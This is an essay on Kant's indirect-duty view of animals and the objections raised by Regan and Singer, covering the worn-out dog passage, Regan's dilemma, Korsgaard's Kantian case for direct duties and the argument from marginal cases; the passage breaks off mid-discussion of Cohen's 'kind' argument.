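# Critics of Kant's indirect-duty view of animals: Regan, Singer and the argument from marginal cases

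## What is an indirect-duty view, and why did Kant hold one?

An indirect-duty view holds that some ways of treating animals are wrong, but that they never wrong the animal. On this view, someone who treats an animal badly breaks a duty to a human being, perhaps to himself. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) is the most famous philosopher to have held such a view. He thought that human beings have duties only to human beings, but he condemned cruelty to animals because he believed a cruel person damages something in himself that he needs for treating people well. From the 1970s on, the American philosopher Tom Regan and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer criticized this position. Regan argued for animal rights, while Singer argued as a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by how well they serve the interests of everyone affected. Peter Carruthers later defended an indirect-duty view based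 on the idea of a contract among rational agents.

Regan (1985), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, an essay that sketches his longer book of the same title, gives the example of a neighbour who kicks your dog. Nearly everyone would say that the neighbour has done something wrong. Someone with an indirect-duty view agrees, but thinks he has wronged you, by upsetting you or damaging your property, and not the dog. In the same way, if he smashed your car's windscreen, he would wrong you and not the car.

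A direct duty is a duty to a being, and whoever breaks it wrongs that being. An indirect duty concerns one being but is a duty to another, or to oneself. Regan summarises the indirect-duty view as the claim that we have duties "regarding" animals but none "to" them. Knowing who benefits from a duty does not tell us which kind it is. Müller (2022), in *Kantianism for Animals*, gives the example of a babysitter who has promised a parent to look after a child. The child benefits, but her duty is to the parent.

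The kicked dog in the example has an owner, but Kant's version of the indirect-duty view also covers strays. In his published account, the kicker has the duty to himself, so a man who kicks an ownerless dog on an empty road still does wrong. If the only wrong lay in upsetting you or damaging your property, your neighbour would do no wrong by kicking a stray.

Kant also uses "indirect" in a sense that differs from Regan's. Müller and Timmermann (2005, *When the Tail Wags the Dog*) both point out that, for Kant, an indirect duty is an action that is not a duty in itself but happens to be a means of doing one's duty. Timmermann gives the example of a debt that can be repaid only by cheque. The debtor must write the cheque, but there is nothing good about cheque-writing as such. Kindness to animals is indirect in this sense as well, since Kant values it as a means of keeping up one's sympathy.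 Regan's sense is now the usual one in animal ethics.

### Persons and things

Kant's case against duties to animals begins in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), on the way to his principle that one must never treat humanity merely as a means. Scholars cite Kant by volume and page of the standard German edition, and the passage is at 4:428. Korsgaard (2012), in *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, reconstructs the reasoning about rational beings that surrounds it. With her help the argument goes like this:

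1. The things people ordinarily pursue, such as food or comfort, have worth only because somebody wants them. Their worth is relative.
2. Still, a person who chooses for reasons treats his own ends as really worth pursuing, and in doing so he treats himself as mattering in his own right. Every other rational being does the same, on the same ground. So rational nature is an end in itself: it has a value of its own, and nobody may treat it merely as a means.
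3. Natural beings without reason, Kant writes, "have only a relative worth, as means". He calls them things, and he calls rational beings persons.
4. Animals are beings without reason.
5. So animals have only relative worth, as means, and we owe them nothing.

Korsgaard (2004), in *Fellow Creatures*, distinguishes reason in Kant's sense from intelligence. A puppy that learns to avoid porcupines after meeting one shows intelligence. Reason is the further ability to notice that one is inclined to do something, to ask whether the inclination gives one a good reason to do it, and to act on the answer. Korsgaard believes that only human beings have this ability, though she treats the question as empirical and allows that some other species might have it. To refute Kant's premise that animals lack reason, an experiment would therefore have to show that an animal assesses its own reasons, not just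 that it learns fast.

Unlike Descartes, who described animals as machines, Kant accepted that they feel. Baranzke (2004) points out in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* that Kant credits animals with sensation and choice, and speaks of their suffering without suggesting that it might be unreal.

Kant argues for the step from "animals are only means" to "we owe them nothing" twelve years later, in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). To have a duty to someone, he writes, is to be under "moral constraint by that subject's will" (6:442). Korsgaard explains the idea through promises. Suppose Anna promises to meet Ben for lunch. Ben can now decide whether to hold her to it or let her off. Kant extends this to duties that nobody has promised to perform. Rational beings can make claims on one another because they all will the same moral laws, and each can appeal to those laws against the others.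 A dog takes no part in making the laws and cannot appeal to them, so its will puts nobody under an obligation.

Korsgaard notices that Kant bases his view of animals' value on his view of obligation, not the other way round. He argues that animals lack the value of ends in themselves because they cannot place us under obligations. To answer him, a critic therefore has to show that we can owe something to a being that cannot demand it, and not only that a dog's life is rich or precious. If the critic cannot show this, then, as Broadie and Pybus (1974) state in *Kant's Treatment of Animals*, one may with moral justification use any being that is not a person merely as a means.

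Regan uses the terms "moral agents" and "moral patients" for the two groups that Kant separates. In an extract from his book that follows the editors' *Introduction to Part One* in an animal ethics anthology, he defines moral agents as individuals who can apply impartial moral principles to what they do and freely choose whether to act on them, so it is fair to hold them responsible. Moral patients cannot do this, so an infant or a dog that hurts someone does nothing wrong. Others can still harm or benefit moral patients, and Regan thinks that moral agents can treat them rightly or wrongly. His human examples are infants, young children, and people of any age whose mental disabilities keep them from governing their conduct by moral principles. In his preface to the book, on the National Humanities Center's page *The Case for Animal Rights* (2011), Regan writes that Kant counts only moral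 agents as ends in themselves, whereas he would include many moral patients, some of them animals.

### The worn-out dog

Kant's argument so far includes no reason to treat an animal well. He gave his students one reason and published a somewhat different one.

Kant's *Lectures on Ethics* survive as students' notes. In *Kant in the Classroom*, Steve Naragon counts thirteen manuscripts that go back to a single set of notes, including the one on which Louis Infield's English translation is based. In the passage on animals (27:459), Kant compares a dog's long and faithful service to that of a deserving human servant. Such service from a human calls for a reward, so the master ought to keep the dog until it dies. Doing so keeps him in practice for his duties to people.

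Kant then considers a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. He says the man fails in no duty to the dog, because the dog "cannot judge". But the man acts inhumanely and damages himself, and a person who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". As evidence, Kant cites William Hogarth's engravings of 1751, *The Four Stages of Cruelty*, in which a boy who torments animals grows into a man who runs over a child with his cart, and then into a murderer. He also tells his students that in England butchers and doctors do not sit on juries, because the sight of death has hardened them. Neither example is good psychological evidence. Hogarth was making a moral point, and the jury rule, even if Kant describes it correctly, shows what the English believed about butchers rather than how the work affected them.

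In Infield's translation of the passage, the man damages "that humanity which it is his duty to show towards mankind". In Peter Heath's later translation, which the blog post *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018) reprints, he damages "the kindly and humane qualities in himself". Since "humanity" is elsewhere Kant's technical term for the rational nature that makes someone an end in itself, Infield's sentence could suggest that shooting a dog reduces a man's dignity as a person. Heath's makes it clear that the damage is to his character. Infield's phrase "his duty to the dog" might also lead a reader to think that the man had such a duty, whereas in Heath's translation he breaches no duty of any sort to the dog.

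In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:443), Kant argues that violent and cruel treatment of animals is opposed to a human being's duty to himself, because "it dulls his shared feeling of their suffering" and gradually uproots a natural disposition that is very useful to morality in his relations with other people. Gratitude to an old horse or dog is likewise a duty to oneself. Kant can accept that we feel we owe it to the animal, but he thinks this is a mistake. He calls it an "amphiboly", by which he means here that we take a duty to ourselves for a duty to another being. On Müller's reading, the confusion persists even after it is pointed out, much as an optical illusion does.

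The idea that kindness to animals is really a duty to somebody else is much older than Kant. Müller finds it in the Stoics, Maimonides and Thomas Aquinas, who directed the duty towards God or other human beings. Kant's innovation was to direct it towards oneself. The lecture notes do not quite fit this, since they describe duties regarding animals as indirect duties to humanity. Timmermann suspects that Kant or the note-taker made a slip. Baranzke thinks that in the lectures Kant was working through Alexander Baumgarten's textbook, which gave animals and spirits their own heading, and that he later moved the duties regarding animals under the duties to oneself. Either way, the *Metaphysics of Morals* should carry more weight, because Kant wrote and published it himself.

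Baranzke and Müller both reject the critics' usual assumption that Kant's view depends entirely on the claim that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people. Baranzke points out that Kant discusses cruelty among the perfect duties to oneself, which leave no latitude about when to comply, and not among the duties to other people. Müller argues that we must keep ourselves in good moral condition whether or not we will ever need our sympathy. For example, a castaway who would never see another human being again would still have a duty not to torture the goats on his island.

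They are right that the duty does not lapse when no human being is in danger. But Kant's reason for it, that cruelty dulls sympathy, is still a psychological claim, and it might be false of some people. Timmermann accepts the consequence that if neglecting animals had no bad effect on our moral capacities, we would have no such duty. Baranzke makes a stronger argument, that mistreating an animal fails to respect the humanity in one's own person, but it rests largely on where Kant placed the passage. In the passage itself, Kant discusses sympathy and how cruelty dulls it.

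### What Kant permits and forbids

Some of Kant's remarks about animals seem to permit treating them in any way we like. In an essay on the beginnings of human history, he imagines the first man telling a sheep that nature gave it its pelt for his use, and he treats this as the moment when man grasped that he was an end in himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* quotes his *Anthropology* (1798), where he says that one may "deal and dispose" of irrational animals at one's discretion.

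His practical rules are much stricter. People may kill animals, but only quickly and painlessly, and not for sport. They may put animals to work, but not beyond the animals' strength. Korsgaard sees something like the golden rule here, since Kant says we should demand only such work as we must do ourselves. Old horses and dogs that have served a household deserve gratitude, as if they were members of it, and a master who turns out an ass or a dog that no longer earns its keep shows "a small mind". Kant even cites Leibniz as an example, because he put a worm back on its leaf after observing it. Kant says nothing directly about eating meat, although he presumably had food in mind when he allowed killing.

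Experiments on animals are the hardest case. In the lectures Kant says that vivisectionists act cruelly but can justify it, because their aim is praiseworthy and animals are man's instruments. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he rejects painful experiments done "for the sake of mere speculation" when the same end could be reached in another way. Korsgaard finds that sentence unclear. If Kant means two separate prohibitions, he rules out every painful experiment done from mere curiosity and every one that has a painless substitute. If he means one prohibition with two conditions, he allows a painful experiment that serves only curiosity if there is no other way to get the answer.

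Cholbi expects present-day readers to find many of these rulings plausible, and Timmermann calls the advice "sensible and even progressive" but finds its foundations inadequate. Regan would go much further and end commercial animal farming and animal experiments, but he and Singer both object first to Kant's foundations. If shooting the old dog is wrong only because of what it does to the man, or to the people he will deal with later, then the harm to the dog is no part of the explanation. Schopenhauer complained in the nineteenth century that Kant wanted us to pity animals merely for practice. And if we owe duties only to rational beings, it is hard to see how we could owe any to an infant, or to a person whose cognitive disability is too severe for him ever to reason about what he ought to do.

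## How does Regan argue that Kant's view fails?

Regan makes his main criticism of Kant in section 5.5 of *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He first reads Kant as using "rational beings" to mean moral agents, and as holding that only moral agents are ends in themselves. Treating a plumber as an end, for example, allows us to hire him for his skill but not to force or deceive him into serving us. Most of Regan's arguments rely on the fact that infants are not moral agents.

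Regan first disputes three remarks in Kant's lectures. The first is that animals are not self-conscious. Regan has argued earlier in the book that it makes sense to ascribe self-consciousness to animals and that we can find evidence for it. The second is that a dog cannot judge. If judging means having a concept of a bone and applying it to the thing on the floor, Regan thinks a dog can do it. If Kant means moral judgement, a dog cannot do it, but neither can an infant. The third is that animals exist merely as means to human ends. Regan finds no support for this in the passage, and he holds that an animal's life goes better or worse for the animal, whatever use anyone else has for it.

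The first two points do little to weaken Kant's view. He needs only the premise that animals cannot assess their own reasons, and a dog that recognises a bone, or even itself, may still be unable to do that. The third point is a fair criticism of the lectures but not of Kant's published work, where he does argue that animals lack value because they cannot place us under obligations.

### Using an animal and maltreating it

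Regan next defends Kant against Broadie and Pybus, who had argued that Kant's reasoning would forbid us to use anything at all. Kant warns that if we maltreat animals, we will come to treat people merely as means. But in his theory animals are things, and things are what we should use as means. So his warning seems to be that using some things as means leads us to use people as means. He cannot limit it to animals, because only rationality could morally distinguish them from other things, and he thinks they lack it. He would have to conclude that we should never use anything as a means, even a hammer. Broadie and Pybus call this absurd and point out that it contradicts Kant's own "imperative of skill", the rule that whoever wants an end should take the means to it.

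Regan answers that Broadie and Pybus have confused using an animal with maltreating it. Kant never objects to using animals as beasts of burden. A blind man, for example, uses his guide dog but may treat it with love and devotion.

Regan adds an example to show that Kant can consistently object to the maltreatment of mere things. An angry child breaks his art supplies. He doesn't wrong the supplies, since they have value only as means. We still have reason to stop him, because a child who keeps giving in to rage may in time lash out at people, to whom he has direct duties. Regan thinks Kant can object to the maltreatment of animals on the same ground. On this account, we maltreat animals when we treat them in ways that make them less useful to human beings.

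Regan is right that using is not maltreating, but this definition of maltreatment does not fit Kant well. Kant would condemn a carter for beating his mule even if the mule remained as useful as before. Kant could better answer that animals, unlike hammers, suffer, and that cruelty dulls a sympathy that responds to suffering. Cholbi (2014) reads him this way in *A Direct Kantian Duty to Animals*. On this reading, dogs and hammers differ in how they affect us, and Kant need not give them different moral standing.

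Regan's reply does not answer Broadie and Pybus's second objection. Kant holds that duties bind rational beings as such, but the claim that cruelty to animals hardens people is, if true, only a fact about human psychology.

### The child tortured once

Regan next considers human moral patients, such as young children, who are not moral agents. If only moral agents are ends in themselves, a young child has value merely as a means, and nobody can wrong her directly. If someone tortures her for hours, Kant has to explain the wrong by its effect on the torturer's character, which may become "hard" towards moral agents.

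Regan then imagines a case in which torture does not lead to a habit of cruelty. He supposes that he tortures only one child in his whole life. He is squeamish at first, but he steels himself and uses all his imagination to terrify her. Finding that he has no taste for torture, he lets her go and never tortures anyone again. Regan thinks Kant must say that the torturer did nothing wrong to the child, however implausible that seems.

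The example raises the questions of whether Regan wronged the child and whether he did anything wrong at all. On his reading of Kant, he would not have wronged her even if he had become a habitual sadist, so the fact that he formed no habit matters only to the second question.

Kantians can reply to the second question that, in Kant's published account, the duty is to oneself, and a person can breach such a duty at the moment of acting. Timmermann compares this duty to truthfulness. For Kant, a liar violates a duty to himself even when the other person has no right to the truth, as when a murderer comes to the door and asks where your friend is. The lie is wrong when he tells it, whether or not he is likely to lie again. If cruelty is like this, the torturer breached a duty to himself during those hours, however well he behaved afterwards. Broadie and Pybus even argue that Kant should have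 relied on duties to oneself throughout. They say that whenever we violate a duty to others, we also fail to do justice to our own rational nature, and so violate a duty to ourselves.

The reply works only if the cruelty itself breaches the duty. Kant's stated reason for the duty is that cruelty dulls sympathy, which is hard to apply to a torturer whose sympathy is fully intact the next morning. *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms* (2014) defends a more recent version of the indirect-duty view that has the same difficulty. It starts from a duty to cultivate virtuous dispositions and derives a duty not to treat animals in ways that erode our virtues or develop vices. A torturer whose dispositions don't change seems to have complied with that duty. Allen Wood, a Kant scholar whom Timmermann quotes, describes the reverse case. If torturing puppies happened to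 vent our aggression and make us kinder to people, Kant's argument would apparently make it a duty to torture them.

A Kantian might say instead that the torturer deliberately suppresses his sympathy while torturing the child, and that this is bad enough even if his sympathy later returns. But a surgeon before the invention of anaesthetics had to do the same. The difference is that the surgeon's patient suffers for the sake of a cure and the child suffers for nothing, so we can't explain why the torturer misuses himself without mentioning what he does to the child.

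So even if the reply shows that he did wrong, it leaves out the victim. Cholbi makes this objection about animals, arguing that disregarding their welfare "misuses our moral agency because it wrongs animals" and that Kant has the explanation the wrong way round. The comparison with truthfulness does not help, because defining cruelty requires mentioning suffering, while lying can be defined without mentioning any harm to the hearer. Timmermann does not rest his own view on the reply either. He gives animal pain direct moral weight and Kant's reasons a subordinate role. Those reasons may explain, for instance, why killing an old dog after ten years of faithful service is ungrateful as well as cruel.

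### Why would cruelty spread?

Regan grants, for the sake of argument, Kant's psychological claim that someone who enjoys hurting moral patients will go on to hurt moral agents. He argues that cruelty can spread this way only because both groups suffer and show it in similar ways. If infants on the rack showed no sign of pain, a sadist would have no reason to expect that putting adults on it would produce the suffering he enjoys. And if infants and adults behave alike under torture, it is reasonable to believe that their suffering is alike.

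Kant accepts that causing a moral agent gratuitous suffering breaches a direct duty to that agent. Justice requires us to treat relevantly similar cases in the same way. Regan concludes that causing a moral patient the same suffering must also breach a direct duty to that patient. A Kantian may object that only the agent can act on the moral law. Regan calls this "true but irrelevant", because the issue is the capacity to suffer, which both have. He states the argument about human patients, but it applies equally to animals, since Kant's story about the worn-out dog depends on their being able to suffer.

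Kant can dispute the word "irrelevant", because similar losses do not always create similar duties. Suppose Carla keeps a hundred pounds that Dev lent her and that Ella was hoping to receive as a present. Dev and Ella both go without the money, but Carla owes it only to Dev. Kant thinks that duties in general depend on what others can claim from us, so similar suffering does not settle who has a claim. Regan does not refute this view, because he assumes that the duty not to torture an adult rests on the adult's pain.

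It is a good assumption, though. An adult being tortured complains that it hurts, and he would have the same complaint if he had lost the ability to reason morally that morning. To resist Regan, Kant must hold that the man's pain stopped giving him a moral claim when he lost that ability.

The dissertation *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* (2004) raises a related problem, which is that Kant encourages us to exploit an analogy between animals and people that he regards as mistaken. It would be more consistent for him to advise us not to make the mistake. A butcher who had learned to see a calf as a thing would then be in no danger of becoming hard towards people. Kant could answer that we flinch at an animal's pain whatever we believe about its standing. That may well be true, but then we are responding to the pain itself rather than to an analogy with people.

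### Regan's dilemma

A defender of Kant may protest that he never meant to exclude infants. Kant speaks of humanity, and perhaps he means that all human beings are ends in themselves. Regan allows that Kant may have thought so, but denies that he could think so consistently. He offers Kant a choice:

- If human moral patients are ends in themselves, then being a moral agent may be enough to make someone an end in itself, but it is not necessary. Kant has to give up a central tenet of his theory.
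- If human moral patients are not ends in themselves, they are things with only relative value. We then have no direct duties to them, and Kant is open to the charge of arbitrariness.

Regan recommends the first option. He argues that human moral patients are individuals whose experiences make their lives go well or badly for them, and that this is enough to make them objects of direct moral concern. But many animals are like them in this respect, and "logic plays no favorites". Anyone who accepted direct duties to these humans but denied them to such animals would be guilty of speciesism.

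Kant's writings give some support to both parts of Regan's diagnosis. In a passage that Müller quotes in his chapter *Kantian Moral Concern, Love, and Respect*, Kant says that when we benefit others we must go by their idea of happiness, not our own, except with children and "the mentally disturbed". He evidently counts them among the people we have a duty to benefit. But he writes in the *Groundwork* (4:435) that morality is the only condition under which a rational being can be an end in itself. Korsgaard takes this to mean that the capacity for moral choice is what marks someone out as an end in itself, which is close to Regan's reading.

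The second option is harder to rule out than Regan suggests. Timmermann holds that we treat infants well for the sake of their incipient rationality, and he suggests that people who can never gain or recover full autonomy should probably have the same moral status as animals. Most people will find this hard to accept about a severely disabled child, but it is consistent, and it is arbitrary only if Regan has already shown that suffering is what matters. The dilemma therefore depends on Regan's argument about how cruelty spreads. He also needs a further premise to move from human patients to animals, since a Kantian might include all human beings on some other ground, such as belonging to a species whose normal members can reason.

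### Are Kant's formulas equivalent?

Kant states the categorical imperative, his supreme principle of morality, in several formulas that he considers basically the same. The Formula of Universal Law allows one to act only on a maxim, or personal principle of action, that one could will as a law for everyone. The Formula of the End in Itself requires one to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. Regan argues that these two formulas are not equivalent. He imagines that he is considering vegetarianism because of how intensive farms treat animals. He can will as a universal law that nobody support such farms by buying their meat, but the second formula gives him no guidance because the animals he is worried about are not human. Regan thinks only "undefended prejudice" could have led Kant to equate the formulas.

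This is the weakest of Regan's arguments. To show that the formulas differ, he needs an act that passes one test and fails the other, but refusing to buy the meat passes both. Everyone could refuse, and a person who refuses treats no human being merely as a means. The second formula gives no reason based on the animals, but it still implies that vegetarianism is permissible.

Buying the meat would be a better test case, provided that it fails under Universal Law, but Regan does not show that it does. Broadie and Pybus think one could will, without contradiction, that everyone always treat animals as if they had no capacity for suffering. If they are right, buying the meat also passes both tests, so the formulas agree but neither protects the animals.

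Whether one could will this depends on what one may imagine when willing a law for everybody. In discussing how the golden rule might apply to animals, Timmermann suggests that each of us think of providing for the possibility of being reduced to our own animality. Someone who did so could hardly will that everyone ignore the pain of beings without reason. Factory farming might then fail under Universal Law but pass under the End in Itself, which would give Regan the mismatch that his vegetarian example does not establish.

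### Kantians who accept direct duties

Some Kantians agree with Regan that we owe duties to animals and try to derive these duties from Kant's own premises. Korsgaard has the most developed argument, which starts from his premise that in choosing we treat our ends as worth pursuing and ourselves as mattering. For example, someone who sets out to buy a cup of coffee expects other people not to block her way for no reason. But the coffee is good only for her, and on Kant's view of knowledge she can't discover that her having it is intrinsically valuable. She is treating what is good for her as good absolutely, as something everyone has some reason to respect.

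Korsgaard distinguishes two senses of "end in itself" that Kant conflated. In the active sense, an end in itself is a being that can make laws for others and so place them under obligations. In the passive sense, it is a being whose good others must treat as good absolutely. Animals are not ends in themselves in the active sense, but Korsgaard argues that a person who chooses an end presupposes only that she is an end in herself in the passive sense.

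Korsgaard gives the example of a woman who decides to grow vegetables. The decision commits her to weeding, even when she does not feel like it. If she weeds because she decided to, she respects her own choice as a kind of law. But she cannot have made the original decision out of respect for her choice, because she had not yet made it. Her only reason then was that growing vegetables would be good for her. And much of what people pursue, such as food, comfort and freedom from fear, is good for them as living creatures and not as makers of laws. Korsgaard concludes that when we choose, we presuppose that the good of any being for whom things can be good or bad is good absolutely. Only rational beings have to presuppose this, but the presupposition can also cover other beings.

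The argument shows that Kant needs a further reason to count only the good of rational beings, but it does not quite show that he is wrong. The gardener might think her comfort matters because she is someone who can choose. Korsgaard replies that the argument does not require this conclusion. It does not require hers either, and she calls hers only "more natural". Ellmers, in *Kant, Korsgaard and the animals*, objects that Kant's text does not support Korsgaard's interpretation and that her argument cannot ground a morality between persons, let alone one that includes animals.

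Korsgaard must also address Kant's claim that we can owe a duty only to someone whose will can bind ours. In her 2018 book *Fellow Creatures*, she distinguishes two ways of owing a duty to someone. That individual may have the authority to make the law, or the content of the law may give them a right. Animals make no moral laws, but a universal law can protect those who had no part in making it. Müller (2022), in *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals*, replies that a duty of the second kind is just what Kant called a duty regarding animals. He also doubts that her account makes duties to animals as important as duties to people. He would give up Kant's assumption that duties to others require mutual constraint.

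He is right about Kant's vocabulary, but Korsgaard gives a different reason for the duty. Kant wants us to spare the dog for the sake of our own character, while Korsgaard wants us to spare it because pain is bad for it. In *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*, she explains that a creature has moral standing if its good should count in our moral decisions for its own sake. If her argument succeeds, animals have standing in this sense, and Regan's complaint about where Kant locates the wrong does not apply to her view.

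Sebo (2005), in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*, argues that if only rational nature counts, humans are badly protected too. Cutting off a man's arm leaves his reason intact, so it would breach only an indirect duty. Sebo concludes that our animal nature must also be an end in itself. A defender of Kant can answer that cutting off the man's arm against his will does fail to respect his reason. Cholbi proposes a direct but imperfect duty, on which we must make animal welfare one of our ends but need not do everything that would promote it, and may weigh benefits and harms to animals in a way that Kantians reject for persons. Kahn (2024), in *Kantian Ethics and our Duties to Nonhuman Animals*, rejects the premise that animals are nonrational. Müller had already objected to similar proposals, arguing that if animals were autonomous in Kant's sense, they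 would have moral duties too.

### Subjects-of-a-life

Regan keeps Kant's idea that certain individuals are never mere resources for others, but he changes who qualifies. In his 2004 preface, on the National Humanities Center's page, he describes "subjects-of-a-life" as beings who perceive, want, remember and anticipate, and to whom it matters what happens to them. To avoid disputes about where to draw the line, he limits his claims in the book to mentally normal mammals of a year or more, while allowing that other animals may qualify. He holds that all subjects-of-a-life have equal "inherent value", however happy, talented or useful they are. This value gives them a right to respectful treatment, so nobody may deliberately harm one of them to produce a greater total benefit for others. R. G. Frey, a utilitarian, objected that some human lives are of much lower quality than others and therefore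 less valuable. Regan replied that Frey had confused the quality of a life with the value of the individual whose life it is. This answers Frey but gives a Kantian no reason to accept inherent value, which Regan postulates because he thinks the best overall moral theory requires it. Regan also treats being a subject-of-a-life as sufficient for inherent value but not necessary, so he leaves open whether humans with too little mental life to qualify might have such value on some other ground.

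## What do Singer's critique and the argument from marginal cases show?

Singer (1974), in *All Animals Are Equal*, starts from the equality of human beings. This premise is far less controversial than a theory of inherent value, which he does not need. He made the essay the opening chapter of *Animal Liberation* (1975) and kept the chapter in the 2023 revision, *Animal Liberation Now*.

### Equal consideration of interests

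Human beings are not in fact equal, since they differ in intelligence, moral capacity, and how much pleasure and pain they can feel. Singer thinks it would be a mistake to defend equality by saying that the races and sexes are equal on average, because the case against racism would then depend on what geneticists find. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord over other people. For Singer, calling people equal means that we should give the same weight to the similar interests of everyone our actions affect.

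Equal consideration does not require us to treat everyone alike. The book version of *All Animals Are Equal* begins with Thomas Taylor, who mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's defence of women's rights in 1792 by arguing that her reasoning would give rights to "brutes" as well. Singer answers that dogs have no right to vote because they cannot vote, just as men have no right to an abortion. Giving equal consideration to children and pigs means recognising that a child growing up in America needs to learn to read, while pigs may need only food, space and the company of other pigs.

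Singer uses a slap to explain what he means by equal pain. If you slap a horse on the rump with your open hand, it probably feels very little, because its skin is thick. The same slap would make a baby cry, so it is worse to slap the baby. But there must be some harder blow, perhaps with a heavy stick, that would hurt the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby. Singer argues that if it is wrong to cause the baby that much pain for no good reason, it is equally wrong to cause the horse that much pain for no good reason. He admits that we can compare pain across species only roughly, but he thinks this is enough, because in farming and much research the animals lose far more than humans gain.

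A being needs only the capacity to suffer in order to have interests. Kicking a stone does nothing against its interests, since it has none, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked. Singer holds that someone who gives the mouse's pain less weight merely because it is a mouse is guilty of speciesism, a prejudice like racism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Ryder coined the word in the 1970s while campaigning in Oxford, and Singer popularized it.

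Singer is a utilitarian, but he does not explicitly base this argument on utilitarianism, as Carruthers points out in *Utilitarianism and Animal Suffering*, a chapter of his book *The Animals Issue*. Singer wants people with other moral theories to accept it too. A Kantian can still resist it. Newton was cleverer than his gardener, but both men could ask themselves whether they had good reason to act as they did. If everyone who can do this at all is a person, and all persons have the same standing, then we can condemn racism without mentioning suffering. To answer the Kantian, Singer has to point to human beings who cannot question their reasons at all.

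### Bentham's answer to Kant

In the chapter of *Animal Liberation* on the history of speciesism, Singer quotes Kant's remark that animals exist merely as means to human ends. He thinks Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, gave the definitive answer at about the same time. Bentham wrote that we should ask "Can they suffer?" rather than whether animals can reason or talk.

Kant knew that animals suffer but denied that their suffering gives them a claim on us, so pointing to their suffering does not by itself answer him. Bentham makes a better argument just before his famous question, "Can they suffer?", where he observes that a full-grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. Regan later raised the same problem about infants against Kant.

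Kant and a utilitarian would also disagree about why it is wrong for a man to shoot a worn-out dog. Kant looks at how the act affects the man's character. A utilitarian can count that too, since a man who grows harsher may later hurt his children, but also counts the dog's fear and pain and the contented years it might have had. These would count against shooting the dog even if the man's character stayed the same.

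For Singer, unlike Kant, the case for treating animals well does not depend on our sympathy for them. In his 1975 preface, he describes a woman who told him how much she loved her pets while she ate a ham sandwich. He and his wife explained that they did not especially love animals but wanted people to treat them as "independent sentient beings".

### The argument in steps

Daniel Dombrowski, who wrote a book on the argument from marginal cases, traces it back to the philosopher Porphyry in the third century. Its name is much more recent. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson proposed it in a 1977 review of Singer's book and an anthology that Singer edited with Regan. In the Polish translation, *Czy zwierzętom przysługują prawa?* (1980), he explains that the argument applies general moral principles to untypical human beings. Regan defended it at length in an article of 1979. It can be set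 out like this:

1. Some humans are not rational agents, and some animals have mental capacities at least equal to theirs.
2. Whether an individual has moral standing depends on its own mental capacities.
3. So if these humans have moral standing, the comparable animals have it too.
4. These humans do have moral standing.
5. So the comparable animals have it too.

The conditional version of the argument stops at step 3. It shows only that we cannot consistently include these humans and leave out comparable animals, not that we owe anything to any animal. The categorical version adds step 4 and concludes that the animals have moral standing.

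Someone who wants to be consistent can therefore accept the conclusion and include the animals, reject step 4 and exclude the humans, or reject step 2 and say that standing depends on something other than an individual's own capacities.

A critic needs only part of the argument from marginal cases to refute Kant's ground for excluding animals. If we have duties to infants, then we can have duties to a being that lacks reason. This holds even if infants differ from dogs in some other way that matters. To show that dogs have moral standing, the critic must also rule out such differences.

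The argument is also a problem for people who think animals count, but less than humans. Narveson wonders whether equal amounts of pain matter equally. He imagines a meter for pure pain whose readings we multiply by 1.0 for Beethoven and by 0.00001 for a shellfish. This discount might make a cognitively disabled woman's agony count for less than a philosopher's headache, and Narveson admits that marginal cases are a serious objection to the idea.

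### Excluding the humans

Singer asks scientists who experiment on animals whether they would use an orphaned human infant if that were the only way to save many lives. He makes the infant an orphan so that the parents' feelings do not affect the answer. An adult ape or cat is more aware of what is happening to it than the infant is, so he thinks an experimenter who would use only the animal is discriminating by species. A scientist might reply that the infant will grow up to be a rational agent. In *Animal Liberation*, Singer avoids this reply by asking about a brain-damaged human instead. He concludes that an experiment on an animal is justifiable only if it is important enough to justify using such a human. He does not claim that no experiment could be that important.

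In a 1983 article on vivisection, R. G. Frey concluded that we must be prepared, in principle, to experiment on humans whose quality of life is no higher than that of the animals we use. He could find nothing that always makes a human life more valuable than an animal's, since some animals have a better quality of life than some humans, and he thought the benefits of medical research justify experiments. He was unhappy with the conclusion and thought it made the case against animal experiments stronger than most people allow. He did not deny that such humans have moral standing, but he reduced the protection it gives them.

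The conditional version of the argument does not show that Frey was wrong. To show that, we need step 4, and the evidence for it is our conviction that someone who tortures an infant wrongs the infant. We are much surer of this than anyone is of a theory about who has standing, so it is reasonable to give up the theory first. People agree less about killing. Singer holds that a newborn has no conception of its own future, and that killing it is therefore less serious than killing an older child or an adult.

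Narveson offers a milder way of rejecting step 4. He suggests that morality might be a bargain among self-interested rational beings, each of whom accepts limits on his conduct because the others do. Infants take no part in the bargain, but their parents want them protected, and everyone else wants them to grow up law-abiding. We also have reason to protect people with severe cognitive disabilities, because they have relatives who love them and because we might become disabled ourselves. Jamieson (1981), in *Rational Egoism and Animal Rights*, replies that a theory that lets us be indifferent to animals on principle would let us be indifferent to these humans too. He is right that Narveson makes their protection depend on what other people happen to want. On Narveson's view, an orphan nobody cared about would have no complaint of her own. Carruthers later tried to give every human direct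 standing within a contract theory.

### Kinds of being and potential reason

Carl Cohen, an American philosopher who defended animal experiments, rejects step 2. He holds that rights belong to moral agents, but that infants and severely disabled people also have them because they are the same kind of being as moral agents, while pigs are not. Nobis (2016) examines this reply and Regan's objections to it in *Tom Regan on ‘Kind’ Arguments Against Animal Rights and For Human Rights*.

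Regan objects that what is true of a group need not be true of each member. Some babies are born with a brain stem but no brain, and they plainly do not lead moral lives. Nobis thinks Cohen can answer this, because we can say that human beings are the kind of being that walks on two legs even though some of them can't walk.

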